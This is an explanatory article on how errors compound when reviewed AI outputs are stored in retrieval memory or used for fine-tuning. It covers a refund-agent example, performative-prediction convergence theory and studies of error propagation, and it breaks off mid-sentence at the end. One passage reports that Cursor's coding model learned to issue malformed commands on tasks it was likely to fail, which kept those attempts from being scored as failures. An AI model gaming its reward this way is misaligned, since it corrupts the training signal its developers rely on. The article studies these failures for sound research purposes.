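# Self-reinforcing error when corrections to AI outputs feed back into memory and training

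## What is fed back to the model, and where is it stored?

In a correction loop, a verifier accepts or corrects an AI system's outputs, the system stores the results, and the stored material shapes its later outputs. The verifier can be a person (a reviewer), a set of software tests or another model. Companies build these loops because a deployed language model otherwise repeats its mistakes. A customer-service agent that misreads a rule will keep misreading it, however often staff correct the result by hand. Storing the corrections should prevent this, but the system also stores whatever the verifier got wrong and reuses those entries like any others.

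Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that decides 1,000 refund requests a week. The shop refunds damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. A reviewer reads 200 of the decisions, picked at random, and either accepts each one or replaces it with the right decision. The shop stores both the accepted and the corrected decisions, and the agent uses them in later weeks. The agent's one recurring error is that it sometimes counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date.

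One customer reports a crack in her kettle 35 days after ordering it and 23 days after delivery. The agent counts from the order date and refuses the refund. The reviewer notices the delivery date, changes the decision and adds a note that the period runs from delivery. Two days later the agent makes the same mistake and refuses a refund on a lamp. The reviewer accepts this refusal because it cites a date, its arithmetic is correct and it looks like every valid refusal from that morning. The store now holds two contradictory entries about goods that arrived late, and the lamp entry is recorded as approved, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

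### Two places to keep a correction

The first place is retrieval memory, a store of text outside the model. When the reviewer saves the kettle case, an embedding model (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists) computes a vector for the request. The system files that vector together with the decision and the note. When a new request arrives, say for a toaster that also came late, the system computes its vector too and compares it with the stored ones, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

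$$\mathrm{sim}(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the new request and $e_i$ is the vector of stored entry $i$. The system picks the few entries with the highest scores, often drops any below a threshold, and pastes the text of the rest into the prompt alongside the toaster request. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, do not change. The agent will probably grant the refund if the system retrieves the kettle entry, but the lamp entry would give it a worked example of refusing a refund, and the system may retrieve both.

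A stored correction may also never get back to the model. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) worked with business support agents that turn users' factual corrections into short entries. When tested on 110 real customer queries about the corrected points, the agent retrieved a plainly worded entry for only 52.3% of them. Repeatedly rewriting each entry and testing it against the live retrieval system raised the figure to 77.3%. This helps because a correction has no effect unless the system finds it, but the same process would presumably make a wrong entry easier to find too.

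The second place is the weights themselves. Fine-tuning is further training that changes them, and a stored decision can enter it in two ways. As a training example, it becomes a pair: the request $x_i$ and the approved decision $y_i$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the approved decisions more probable, by reducing

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The kettle pair pushes the model towards granting refunds on late deliveries, and the lamp pair pushes it away from granting them. No term in the sum records whether the reviewer was right. The other way to train on a verdict is to use it as a reward, meaning a score for something the model produced. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so a reviewer who accepts the lamp refusal rewards the model for it.

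*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a live customer-service model that handles real refunds and is corrected by fine-tuning. It works at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. A separate, stronger model inspects its conversations around the clock. When a confirmed failure comes from the model rather than from a faulty tool or rule, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and attaches a verified repair. A copy of the model that sees the diagnosis and the repair then serves as the teacher in training a copy that sees neither. Over five rounds, the share of cases that inspection found to be bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. That share depends on the inspection being right, but customer satisfaction also improved, from 4.6 points below that of the model Keeta was replacing to about level with it. A person approves each release, but the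 selection of failures and the training run automatically.

Users can supply rewards without knowing that they are training a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the maker of the code editor Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards, and releases new weights as often as every five hours once they pass automatic tests. Leaving examples out of training can shape the model as much as including them. At first the team threw away any example in which the model had issued a malformed command. The model then learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. The team fixed this by counting them as failures.

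An entry in retrieval memory can affect the next request, whereas fine-tuning has to wait for a release. However, the entry reaches only requests that resemble it, while new weights are used for every request, including those unlike anything in the training data. Errors are also much easier to remove from an external store than from the weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates external stores as the strongest form of memory for tracing where an entry came from and logging its deletion, and weights as the weakest. Removing one correction from the weights may take further editing or retraining. The shop could go back to last month's weights, but it would lose every good correction made since.

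Deleting the lamp entry, by contrast, takes a moment once somebody knows it is wrong. But deleting it doesn't change any later decisions that the agent made with the entry in its prompt, and the shop may have stored those too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this spread of stored mistakes to later tasks error propagation.

### Accepted, corrected and never reviewed

An accepted output is the model's own work plus a person's approval. Lightdash, a data-analysis product, stores outputs of this kind. An administrator or developer marks a chart that the agent made as verified, and the agent can then use it as a reference example for similar questions. According to Lightdash, the mark records a person's judgment and does not retrain the model. A corrected output contains something the model did not produce, such as the note about delivery dates. Many systems also store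 material that nobody has reviewed, such as the week's other 800 decisions in the refund example, which contain no outside information.

*Help Without Being Asked* (2026) presents Vigil, a deployed support agent that follows the conversation after a human analyst takes over, extracts the analyst's solution and stores it as a new question and answer. The analyst supplies the knowledge, but the agent determines what is recorded as the answer. Vigil's later checks apply after it has reused the entry.

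Reviewed entries can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, like the lamp refusal. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects. Suppose the agent errs in one decision out of ten, so that 20 of the 200 reviewed decisions are wrong, and the reviewer's verdicts come out as follows:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
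| Agent's decision was right | 174 | 6 (false negatives) | 180 |
| Agent's decision was wrong | 5 (false positives) | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 179 | 21 | 200 |

This reviewer is fairly good, catching three errors in four and overturning only one right decision in thirty. Of the 179 accepted entries, 5 are wrong, or about 3%. If a request can only end in a refund or a refusal, overturning a right decision creates a wrong one, so 6 of the 21 corrected entries are also wrong, or 29%. This share is much higher because the agent is usually right, so even rare false alarms make up a large part of the corrections. Yet corrected entries look like the most trustworthy ones in the store, because a person wrote them.

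Of the 200 reviewed entries, 11 are wrong, or 5.5%, compared with 10% for the agent on its own. If the shop also stores the 800 decisions that nobody read, it adds about 80 more errors, bringing the error rate of all the stored data to 9.1%, nearly as high as the agent's own. These percentages treat all errors alike. Five unrelated errors would do less damage than five refusals that all count from the order date, because the refusals would all support the same mistake whenever a delivery was late.

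### Where the idea came from

Two systems from 2022 set the pattern for retrieval memory, and neither stored its missed errors during the main tests. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) attached a memory to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. When given a question about a word, GPT-3 produced both an answer and its interpretation of the question. If it interpreted "what word is similar to good?" as a request for a word that sounds similar, the user could say that the question was about meaning, without having to know the answer. The system stored the question as a key and the feedback as its value, then added the feedback to the prompt when a similar question came up. The design relies on the paper's explicit assumption that a fixed model makes similar errors on similar inputs, so feedback on one input can be used for another.

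With simulated users, the share of such word questions that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Gains on judging moral situations were smaller, from 48% to 60% with one kind of feedback. Madaan and colleagues expected the memory to collect feedback between retrainings, which could later be used for fine-tuning. Memory and fine-tuning are therefore often two stages of the same process, and an error first stored as text that could be deleted can end up in the model's weights.

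Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, let users correct the reasoning behind an answer. When their system, TeachMe, concluded that a magnet can pick up a penny, it listed the statements behind that conclusion, and the user marked the false one and supplied a true one. TeachMe then retrieved up to five stored statements for each new question. After eight colleagues of the researchers corrected the system on five questions, its score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers in that test, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of the seven, the stored statement that led to the error was true but irrelevant. TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills, but it switched its answer to penguins after retrieving the statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

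The simulated experiments in both papers took their feedback from the answer keys of existing datasets, so by construction the verifier made no false positives or false negatives. Madaan and colleagues let the simulated user stay silent about some errors, and accuracy still rose, but a silent user added nothing to the memory. In the refund shop, an error the reviewer misses is saved to memory as an approved example. The early successes therefore provide little evidence about loops that store accepted outputs.

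### Who approves an entry today

Current products differ considerably in what they feed back and where they store it. *Coaching tools*, from the customer-service agent vendor Ada, describes a procedure close to the kettle case. A member of staff opens a past conversation, picks one of the agent's messages or decisions and writes up to 500 characters on what it should do next time. The software suggests the situations to which the advice applies, and the person can narrow them. Saving puts the advice into the agent's memory for similar conversations. A person writes every entry, but the documented steps go directly from saving to a test conversation, without approval from a second person. Staff can later edit or delete an entry, trace it to the original conversation and see where the agent has used it. Measures of whether it helped are not yet available.

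In GitHub's Copilot Memory, which serves coding agents, the agent itself writes down facts about a codebase. Copilot Memory stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it, and the agent checks those citations against the current code before using the fact. Unused entries expire after 28 days. Users may still have some control over what is stored, since GitHub (2026) describes a permission prompt that states whether an entry will be private or visible to all contributors. One user's approval can therefore share a fact with everyone on the project. Repository owners can delete a shared fact for everyone, but asking the agent to forget it only downvotes it, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

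The citation check is a safeguard, and refund decisions have no close equivalent unless someone links each ruling to the policy text. But if an agent acts on a mistaken convention and its code gets merged, the check will pass because the codebase now matches the mistake.

In other designs, such as the support agents that Hazoom and colleagues studied, a correction stays unpublished until an administrator or the knowledge base's owner approves it, unless the customer has turned on automatic publication.

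### Two questions about any such loop

A loop has settled when another round of storing and reusing no longer changes the decisions. In fine-tuning, the equivalent is a stable point, where retraining the model on the data that results from its use doesn't change it. Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable point under certain conditions.

The refund agent might settle into following the kettle note, in which case it would count from the delivery date and the reviewer would find less and less to correct. It might instead settle into following the lamp refusal and turn down every late delivery. The reviewer would then grow used to refusals that cite the order date, and the store would fill with approved copies of the mistake. This second outcome is lock-in, a state in which the loop keeps reproducing an error and its own data no longer reveal it. Corrections would become rare in both cases,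 so a manager who watched only the number of corrections per week could not tell them apart. Evaluating any correction loop therefore requires checking both whether it settles and whether the behavior it settles on is correct.

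## When does a model that shapes its own data settle down?

The refund agent learns from decisions that its own earlier output helped to produce. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which the model doesn't affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory for models that change their own data through their predictions, which it calls performative. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

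A theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. Large language models do not meet most of these conditions. A simpler feedback loop can meet all of them and still settle on a wrong answer.

### Data that depend on the model

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that people observe once that model is in use. In the refund shop, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the requests that come in and the decisions that the reviewer records while agent $\theta$ is running. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is a number for how badly the model fits an example $z$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it gives rise to:

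$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the data that score them. Organizations rarely know how $\mathcal{D}$ depends on $\theta$, and the usual response is to retrain. They collect the data that the current model gave rise to, fit a new model to them, deploy it and start again. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization:

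$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable point is a model $\theta_{PS}$ with $G(\theta_{PS}) = \theta_{PS}$, which means that no other model would fit the data $\theta_{PS}$ produces any better. A performative optimum $\theta_{PO}$ is a model with the lowest performative risk, which means that it scores best when each model is evaluated on the data that model would produce.

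The stable model and the optimal model can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. For example, suppose there are two kinds of toss. On the first, the coin lands heads with probability $0.6 + 0.3\theta$ and the model forecasts $0.5 + \theta$. On the second, the same formulas apply to tails. The stable point is $\theta \approx 0.14$, where the forecast and the true frequency are both about 64%. The optimum is $\theta = 0.25$, where the model forecasts 75% on the first kind of toss but the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The average squared loss is still lower than at the stable point, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

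*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can match the outcomes it brings about, on average and within every subgroup one might test, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

Most work aims for stability, which is far easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that checking a stable point takes data from only one deployed model. Confirming an optimum would require knowing how every other model would have performed on the data its own deployment would have produced.

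### Why retraining can converge

The convergence theorem needs three assumptions. Sensitivity means that the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The theorem measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness means that the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the example. Strong convexity means that, for every example, the loss curves upwards in the parameters with curvature at least $\gamma$, so it has a single lowest point.

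If these hold and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model:

$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{PS} \rVert$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is one half, ten rounds shrink the remaining distance about a thousandfold.

The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and asks how far apart their successors can be. Suppose for simplicity that the parameters can take any value. The successor $G(\theta')$ minimizes the average loss on the data from $\theta'$, so the slope there is zero. Now replace those data with the data from $\theta$. They differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$, and by smoothness the slope at the same point can rise to at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$. In a bowl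 of curvature $\gamma$, a point where the slope is $g$ lies at most $g/\gamma$ from the bottom. The new minimum, $G(\theta)$, is therefore close to the old one:

$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

If the factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that they all converge to the same point.

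Perdomo and colleagues also bound how far a stable point can be from an optimum. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the example, then

$$\lVert \theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

When the data respond only weakly to the model, retraining finds a model close to the best-scoring one, and nobody has to learn how the data respond.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

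For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues construct a loop that fails to settle without it. To remove strong convexity, they use the linear loss $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$ and every label equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. A linear loss has no curvature, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. If the current model is slightly above zero, the labels are slightly positive and the next model jumps to $-1$. The labels then turn negative, the next model jumps to $1$, and the loop alternates forever. This happens however small $\varepsilon$ is, so weak feedback alone does not guarantee that a loop settles. A strongly convex loss with a sharp kink, which breaks smoothness, can produce the same endless jumping.

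The data may also respond in jumps. Suppose the label is 1 whenever the model's output is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists, because every model produces data that contradict it. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) say such jumps are common because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. They point to public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low. In Wisconsin, students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. The refund shop would create such a jump if it sent every refund above $50 to a stricter reviewer.

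Finally, the data may respond smoothly but too strongly, with $\varepsilon$ at or above $\gamma/\beta$. The model can then diverge without bound. A single equation shows both this and what happens when $\varepsilon$ is just below $\gamma/\beta$.

### How a bias of one dollar becomes five

Suppose the shop lets its agent suggest partial refunds for scratched goods, and that the fair refund for a certain kind of scratch is $\mu$ = \$20. The reviewer sees the agent's suggestion $\theta_t$ before recording an amount. The recorded amount is a weighted average of the fair value and the suggestion, with weight $s$ on the suggestion, plus a fixed bias $\delta$. The bias might come from a habit of rounding up:

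$$y_t = (1-s)\mu + s\,\theta_t + \delta$$

The shop retrains the agent with squared loss, $(y-\theta)^2$. The best fit to these labels is the label itself, so $\theta_{t+1} = y_t$. Writing $e_t = \theta_t - \mu$ for the agent's error gives

$$e_{t+1} = s\,e_t + \delta$$

In the terms of the theorem, $\varepsilon = s$ and $\beta = \gamma = 2$, so the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ becomes $s < 1$. When it holds, the error stops changing at $e = s\,e + \delta$, and the agent settles at

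$$\theta_{PS} = \mu + \frac{\delta}{1-s}$$

Suppose $s = 0.8$ and $\delta$ = \$1, and the agent starts by suggesting the fair price of \$20. After one round it suggests \$21, then \$21.80, then \$22.44. After ten rounds it suggests \$24.46, and its suggestions keep approaching \$25. At \$25, the reviewer's knowledge of the fair price lowers the recorded amount by a fifth of the \$5 error, or \$1, and the rounding raises it by \$1, so the reviewer records the same \$25 that the agent suggested.

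| Weight on the agent's suggestion, $s$ | Final error from a \$1 bias | Rounds to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | \$2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | \$5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | \$10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | \$20 | 45 |
| 1 | grows by \$1 every round | never settles |

The error is \$1 in every row after the first round, so a single retraining is not enough to distinguish a harmless loop from a runaway one. The largest final errors also take the longest to become apparent.

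Without the bias, the agent would reach the fair price for any $s$ below 1, though more slowly as $s$ rises. At $s = 1$, it would keep its initial error. The bias is therefore multiplied by $1/(1-s)$ only when the reviewer adds it to the suggestion each time. A reviewer who believed that \$21 was fair, and averaged that belief with the suggestion, would lead the agent to \$21 and no further, because that loop converges to the reviewer's own view.

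It might seem that the performative optimum would reveal the problem, since it takes the model's effect on the data into account. It doesn't. Substituting the label into the squared loss gives the performative risk

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \big((1-s)(\mu - \theta) + \delta\big)^2$$

This is zero at $\theta = \mu + \delta/(1-s)$, so the stable point is also the optimum. An agent that suggested the fair \$20 would have a performative risk of 1, because the reviewer would keep changing its answer to \$21. The agent that overpays by \$5 has a risk of zero. Random variation in the reviewer's amounts around $y_t$ would add the same constant to every agent's risk, so the ranking would not change.

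Neither stability nor optimality measures distance from the truth, because both compare the model only with the data it gives rise to. This makes sense for the bank, where the higher interest rate changes whether the customer defaults. In the shop, the agent's suggestion changes only the record, not what the scratch is worth. The theorem is still correct about the record, but its conclusions don't involve $\mu$.

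### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the original theorem does not apply. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by treating the data as a function of the model's predictions instead of its weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even when it is not convex in the weights. This approach is also more realistic for correction loops, since reviewers see the model's outputs and not its weights.

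Retraining then converges if

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1$$

where $M$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and $C$ limits how far deployed models can shift the data away from the cases on which their predictions differ. The price is a stricter kind of sensitivity. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which compares probabilities case by case and becomes infinite if one model leads to data that could never occur under another. They prove that the earth mover's distance would not be enough here. In the scratched-goods example, two agents whose suggestions differ by a cent would produce labels that never coincide, so the loop would fail this test, though some random variation in the reviewer's amounts would fix that.

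The guarantee is also weaker for real networks. It gives exact convergence only if the model can represent the average of any two prediction functions it can represent, and a network of fixed size usually can't. For squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove under a stricter condition that retraining gets close to a stable predictor, and gets closer the better the network can approximate the ideal predictor. They tested the theory on a simulated loan application system, using real applicants' records and a network with only six hidden units, far smaller than a language model. Rejected applicants swapped some of their details for those of other people. Retraining settled when the feedback was weak enough for the theory to apply.

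### Loops that keep old data

The function $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends only on the current model, as if each deployment wiped out the effects of earlier ones. A shop that keeps its records is different. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new data depend on the previous data as well:

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\theta_t)$$

In a settled loop, the distribution and the model now form a stable pair, in which the model leaves the distribution unchanged and is the best fit to it. Retraining converges to such a pair if $\varepsilon(1 + \beta/\gamma) < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds how strongly the new data respond to both the model and the earlier data. For squared loss, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to one half. To show that the limit has to fall, Brown and colleagues construct a loop in which the old data and the new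 model push the next labels in the same direction, so their effects add up.

One of their examples resembles a store that replaces a share $k$ of its records each round and keeps the rest:

$$d_t = (1-k)\,d_{t-1} + k\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

If the scratched-goods agent trains on such a store, its error follows

$$e_{t+1} = \big(1 - k(1-s)\big)\,e_t + k\,\delta$$

and the final error is $\delta/(1-s)$, exactly as before. With $s = 0.8$ and a quarter of the records replaced each round, the first retraining adds an error of 25 cents instead of \$1. The agent takes 45 rounds instead of 11 to reach 90% of the final error, but it still ends up overpaying by \$5. This loop settles even though it breaks the general condition of Brown and colleagues, with $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)$ equal to 1.5. Meeting the condition guarantees convergence, but failing it does not prove that a particular loop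 will run away.

Good accuracy doesn't show that a loop has settled. In a loan simulation by Brown and colleagues, the models became highly accurate well before they stopped changing, except when applicants reacted very strongly.

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) retrain on combinations of datasets that resulted from deploying earlier models. They prove that this has the same stable points as retraining on the latest dataset alone, but it changes the speed of convergence and the range of loops that converge. In a variant of the neural-network setting, averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on the feedback factor from 1 to about 1.155. In a credit-scoring simulation, using two datasets instead of one cut the change in loss after each deployment by nearly half in the early rounds, and larger windows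 brought smaller further gains. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that, under the original assumptions, there are problems on which no mixture of past datasets can shrink the error faster than by a factor of $\varepsilon\beta/2\gamma$ per round.

Averaging over past datasets helps most when retraining overshoots, because a dataset that is too high offsets one that is too low. When labels follow the model, as in the shop, averaging only slows the growth of the error. If the shop trains on all rounds so far with equal weight and $s = 0.8$, the error is \$2.31 after ten retrainings, compared with \$4.46 if it uses only the latest data. After a hundred retrainings, it is \$3.29 and still climbing towards \$5. At $s = 1$, using all the data reduces the error after a hundred retrainings from \$100 to about \$5.19, but the error still has no upper limit.

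Farina and Perdomo drop every assumption about how the data respond. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex. If an organization keeps all the models from such a run and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves as the run gets longer. This works even for the example in which the label jumps at one half. Retraining on the full history there produces models that approach one half, which is also the performative optimum.

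Randomizing avoids the need to find a single stable model, which may not exist and, even when it does, can be as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium in a game. But the guarantee is again about the loop's own data. It means no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the labels the mixture produced. If the reviewer keeps rounding up, those labels include the extra dollar.

### Where large language models fall outside the theory

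Strong convexity is the condition that language models most clearly violate. Farina and Perdomo note that even in a simple linear classifier, the log loss is not strongly convex for every example unless one adds a penalty term. A language model trains on a version of the same loss, but through many layers, which also makes the loss non-convex. For smooth non-convex losses, Kehrenberg and colleagues report a weaker guarantee, that certain training methods reach a point where the slope of the loss on the model's own data is small. The model has then nearly stopped changing, but a quite different model might fit the same data much better.

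Switching from weights to predictions doesn't solve the problem. The log loss, as a function of the predicted probability, becomes infinitely steep as the probability of the recorded word approaches zero, so $M$ has no finite value. Its slope is bounded as a function of the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, but its curvature approaches zero as the model becomes confident. The $\chi^2$ requirement is also a problem because many systems never sample the least likely words, so a text that one version of the model could write may be impossible for the next.

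Sensitivity is harder to judge because nobody has measured it for a deployed loop of this kind. A small change in the weights can change an early word in an answer and then everything after it, and a small difference between answers can flip a verdict from accept to reject. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but reviewers gain experience and companies change their rules. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response exists, let alone measure its strength, and they recommend reading their guarantees as conditional.

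Experiments have not filled the gap. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data respond to a range of deployed models, and most experiments add an invented response to an existing dataset. Collecting such data would mean deploying many models, waiting for people to adapt to each one and paying for new labels. The original finite-sample guarantee also cannot be used for text, because the number of examples it needs per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

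Other violations matter less. For example, fine-tuning doesn't find the exact minimum each round, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that a single gradient step per round also converges, under a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$.

A penalty term can restore strong convexity when the loss is already convex, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding one. Developers often use a similar device in fine-tuning, when they penalize a model for moving away from a reference version. In the scratched-goods example, adding $\lambda(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ to the loss changes the final error to

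$$\frac{\delta + \lambda r}{1 + \lambda - s}$$

where $r$ is the reference model's own error. With an accurate reference, $s = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the final error falls from \$5 to \$2.50, and even at $s = 1$ the loop settles, at an error of \$5. But if the reference already overpays by \$5, the penalty makes no difference at $s = 0.8$, and the agent still ends up \$5 too high.

Retrieval memory fits the theory least well. The memory store changes from round to round while the weights stay fixed, and a tiny difference in similarity can decide whether the agent retrieves the kettle correction or the lamp refusal.

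## How does an error in retrieval memory reach later answers?

A wrong entry in retrieval memory has no effect until a similar request retrieves it. If the agent follows the entry and its new decision is also stored, the next similar request can retrieve two wrong examples. Researchers have traced this process in experiments, though the convergence theorems don't cover it. In some experiments, agents built their own stores. In others, researchers planted a known error and followed it.

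### Agents imitate what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, the study that named error propagation, also measured how closely agents imitate their stored examples. For each new task, the researchers compared the request with the retrieved request and the output with the retrieved output, using a program that detects copied code when the outputs were code. The more a new request resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output, a pattern the study calls experience-following.

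Some of this would happen even if agents ignored their memory, because similar questions tend to have similar answers. But retrieval memory is useful only if the agent follows it to some extent. The refund agent has to imitate the kettle decision when a toaster arrives late, and the same tendency makes it imitate the lamp refusal.

The study tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It received 2,392 questions, with four retrieved examples for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path a few seconds ahead. It received 2,000 traffic scenes, with one example for each, and a plan counted as a success if it stayed close enough to the recorded path. The third agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic from connected devices. It received 1,200 cases, with three examples for each.

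Every agent started with a store of 100 or 180 examples. The researchers then compared four rules for adding to it: add nothing, add every output, add the outputs that a language model approves, or add only the outputs that are correct. The agents got the following shares of their tasks right:

| Rule for adding entries | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
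| Everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Automatic filter | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict filter | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing, although the difference for the network agent was only three cases. Performance kept improving over the run with the strict filter but stayed flat or declined with no filter.

The researchers call the strict filter human evaluation, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each output with the known right answer. The bottom row therefore shows what an almost perfect verifier would achieve. A reviewer who misses one error in four, like the one in the refund shop, would probably do worse.

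The automatic filter for EHRAgent was very weak, storing an output whenever the model signalled that it had finished the task. The agent answered about 750 questions correctly, but the filter let in 1,781 new entries, so more than half of them must have been wrong. Accuracy still nearly doubled compared with fixed memory, probably because the agent got only 17% of questions right with its original examples, so even a store that was mostly wrong could be more reliable than the agent. AgentDriver, by contrast, started with recorded drives that had no planning errors, and it performed worse when its own filtered plans were added to them.

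### How much of the damage comes from the errors?

Larger and smaller stores differ in more than their errors, so the researchers ran a second comparison with AgentDriver. They gave the agent the same retrieved examples as before but replaced each stored plan with the correct path. Any difference in performance then had to come from errors in the stored plans.

Under every rule that added entries, the agent did worse from the start with its own stored plans than with corrected ones. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the automatic filter. It narrowed under the strict filter, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own plans than with the corrected ones. Without the errors, storing everything worked about as well as using the automatic filter, which suggests that the filter had helped mainly by keeping errors out rather than by keeping the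 store small.

An error can cause harm without spreading. When the researchers added random noise to AgentDriver's original examples, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the memory store didn't change afterward.

They also tested two rules for deleting entries. The first removes entries that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period. For EHRAgent with the strict filter, it shrank the store from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy. The second judges an entry by what happened when the agent used it. After more than a minimum number of retrievals, about five in these experiments, it deletes the entry if

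$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, $\Phi(q_m, e_m)$ is the verifier's score for the output $e_m$ that the agent then gave to request $q_m$, and $\beta$ is a threshold.

With the strict verifier, this second rule raised EHRAgent's accuracy from about 39% to 42.65% and the network agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. With the automatic verifier, it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. A poor verifier lets wrong entries in and also throws good ones out. In the refund shop, the reviewer who accepted the lamp refusal would probably accept later refusals modelled on it, and each approval would raise the lamp entry's score.

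Deletion helped partly by removing errors and partly by removing entries that were poor guides even if correct. Many of the deleted entries closely matched new requests, but the agent's new outputs did not resemble the stored ones.

More recent models also follow bad entries. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, with several kinds of memory that store lessons from past tasks. They examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 184 of these failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. Of these 184 cases, the item was wrong in 70, the agent misused it in 45, it was valid but did not apply to the task in 41, and the store held a better one in 28.

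The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 failures. Agents also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. So a failure with memory switched on isn't necessarily due to the memory.

### Following one error through a conversation

A wrong answer can influence later answers even if the system never stores it, because the user may believe it and ask the next question accordingly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated this effect from the effect of memory. They drew a causal graph in which $Q^r$ is the user's question in round $r$, $M^r$ is the memory available at that point and $A^r$ is the model's answer. An error in one answer can reach the next by two routes:

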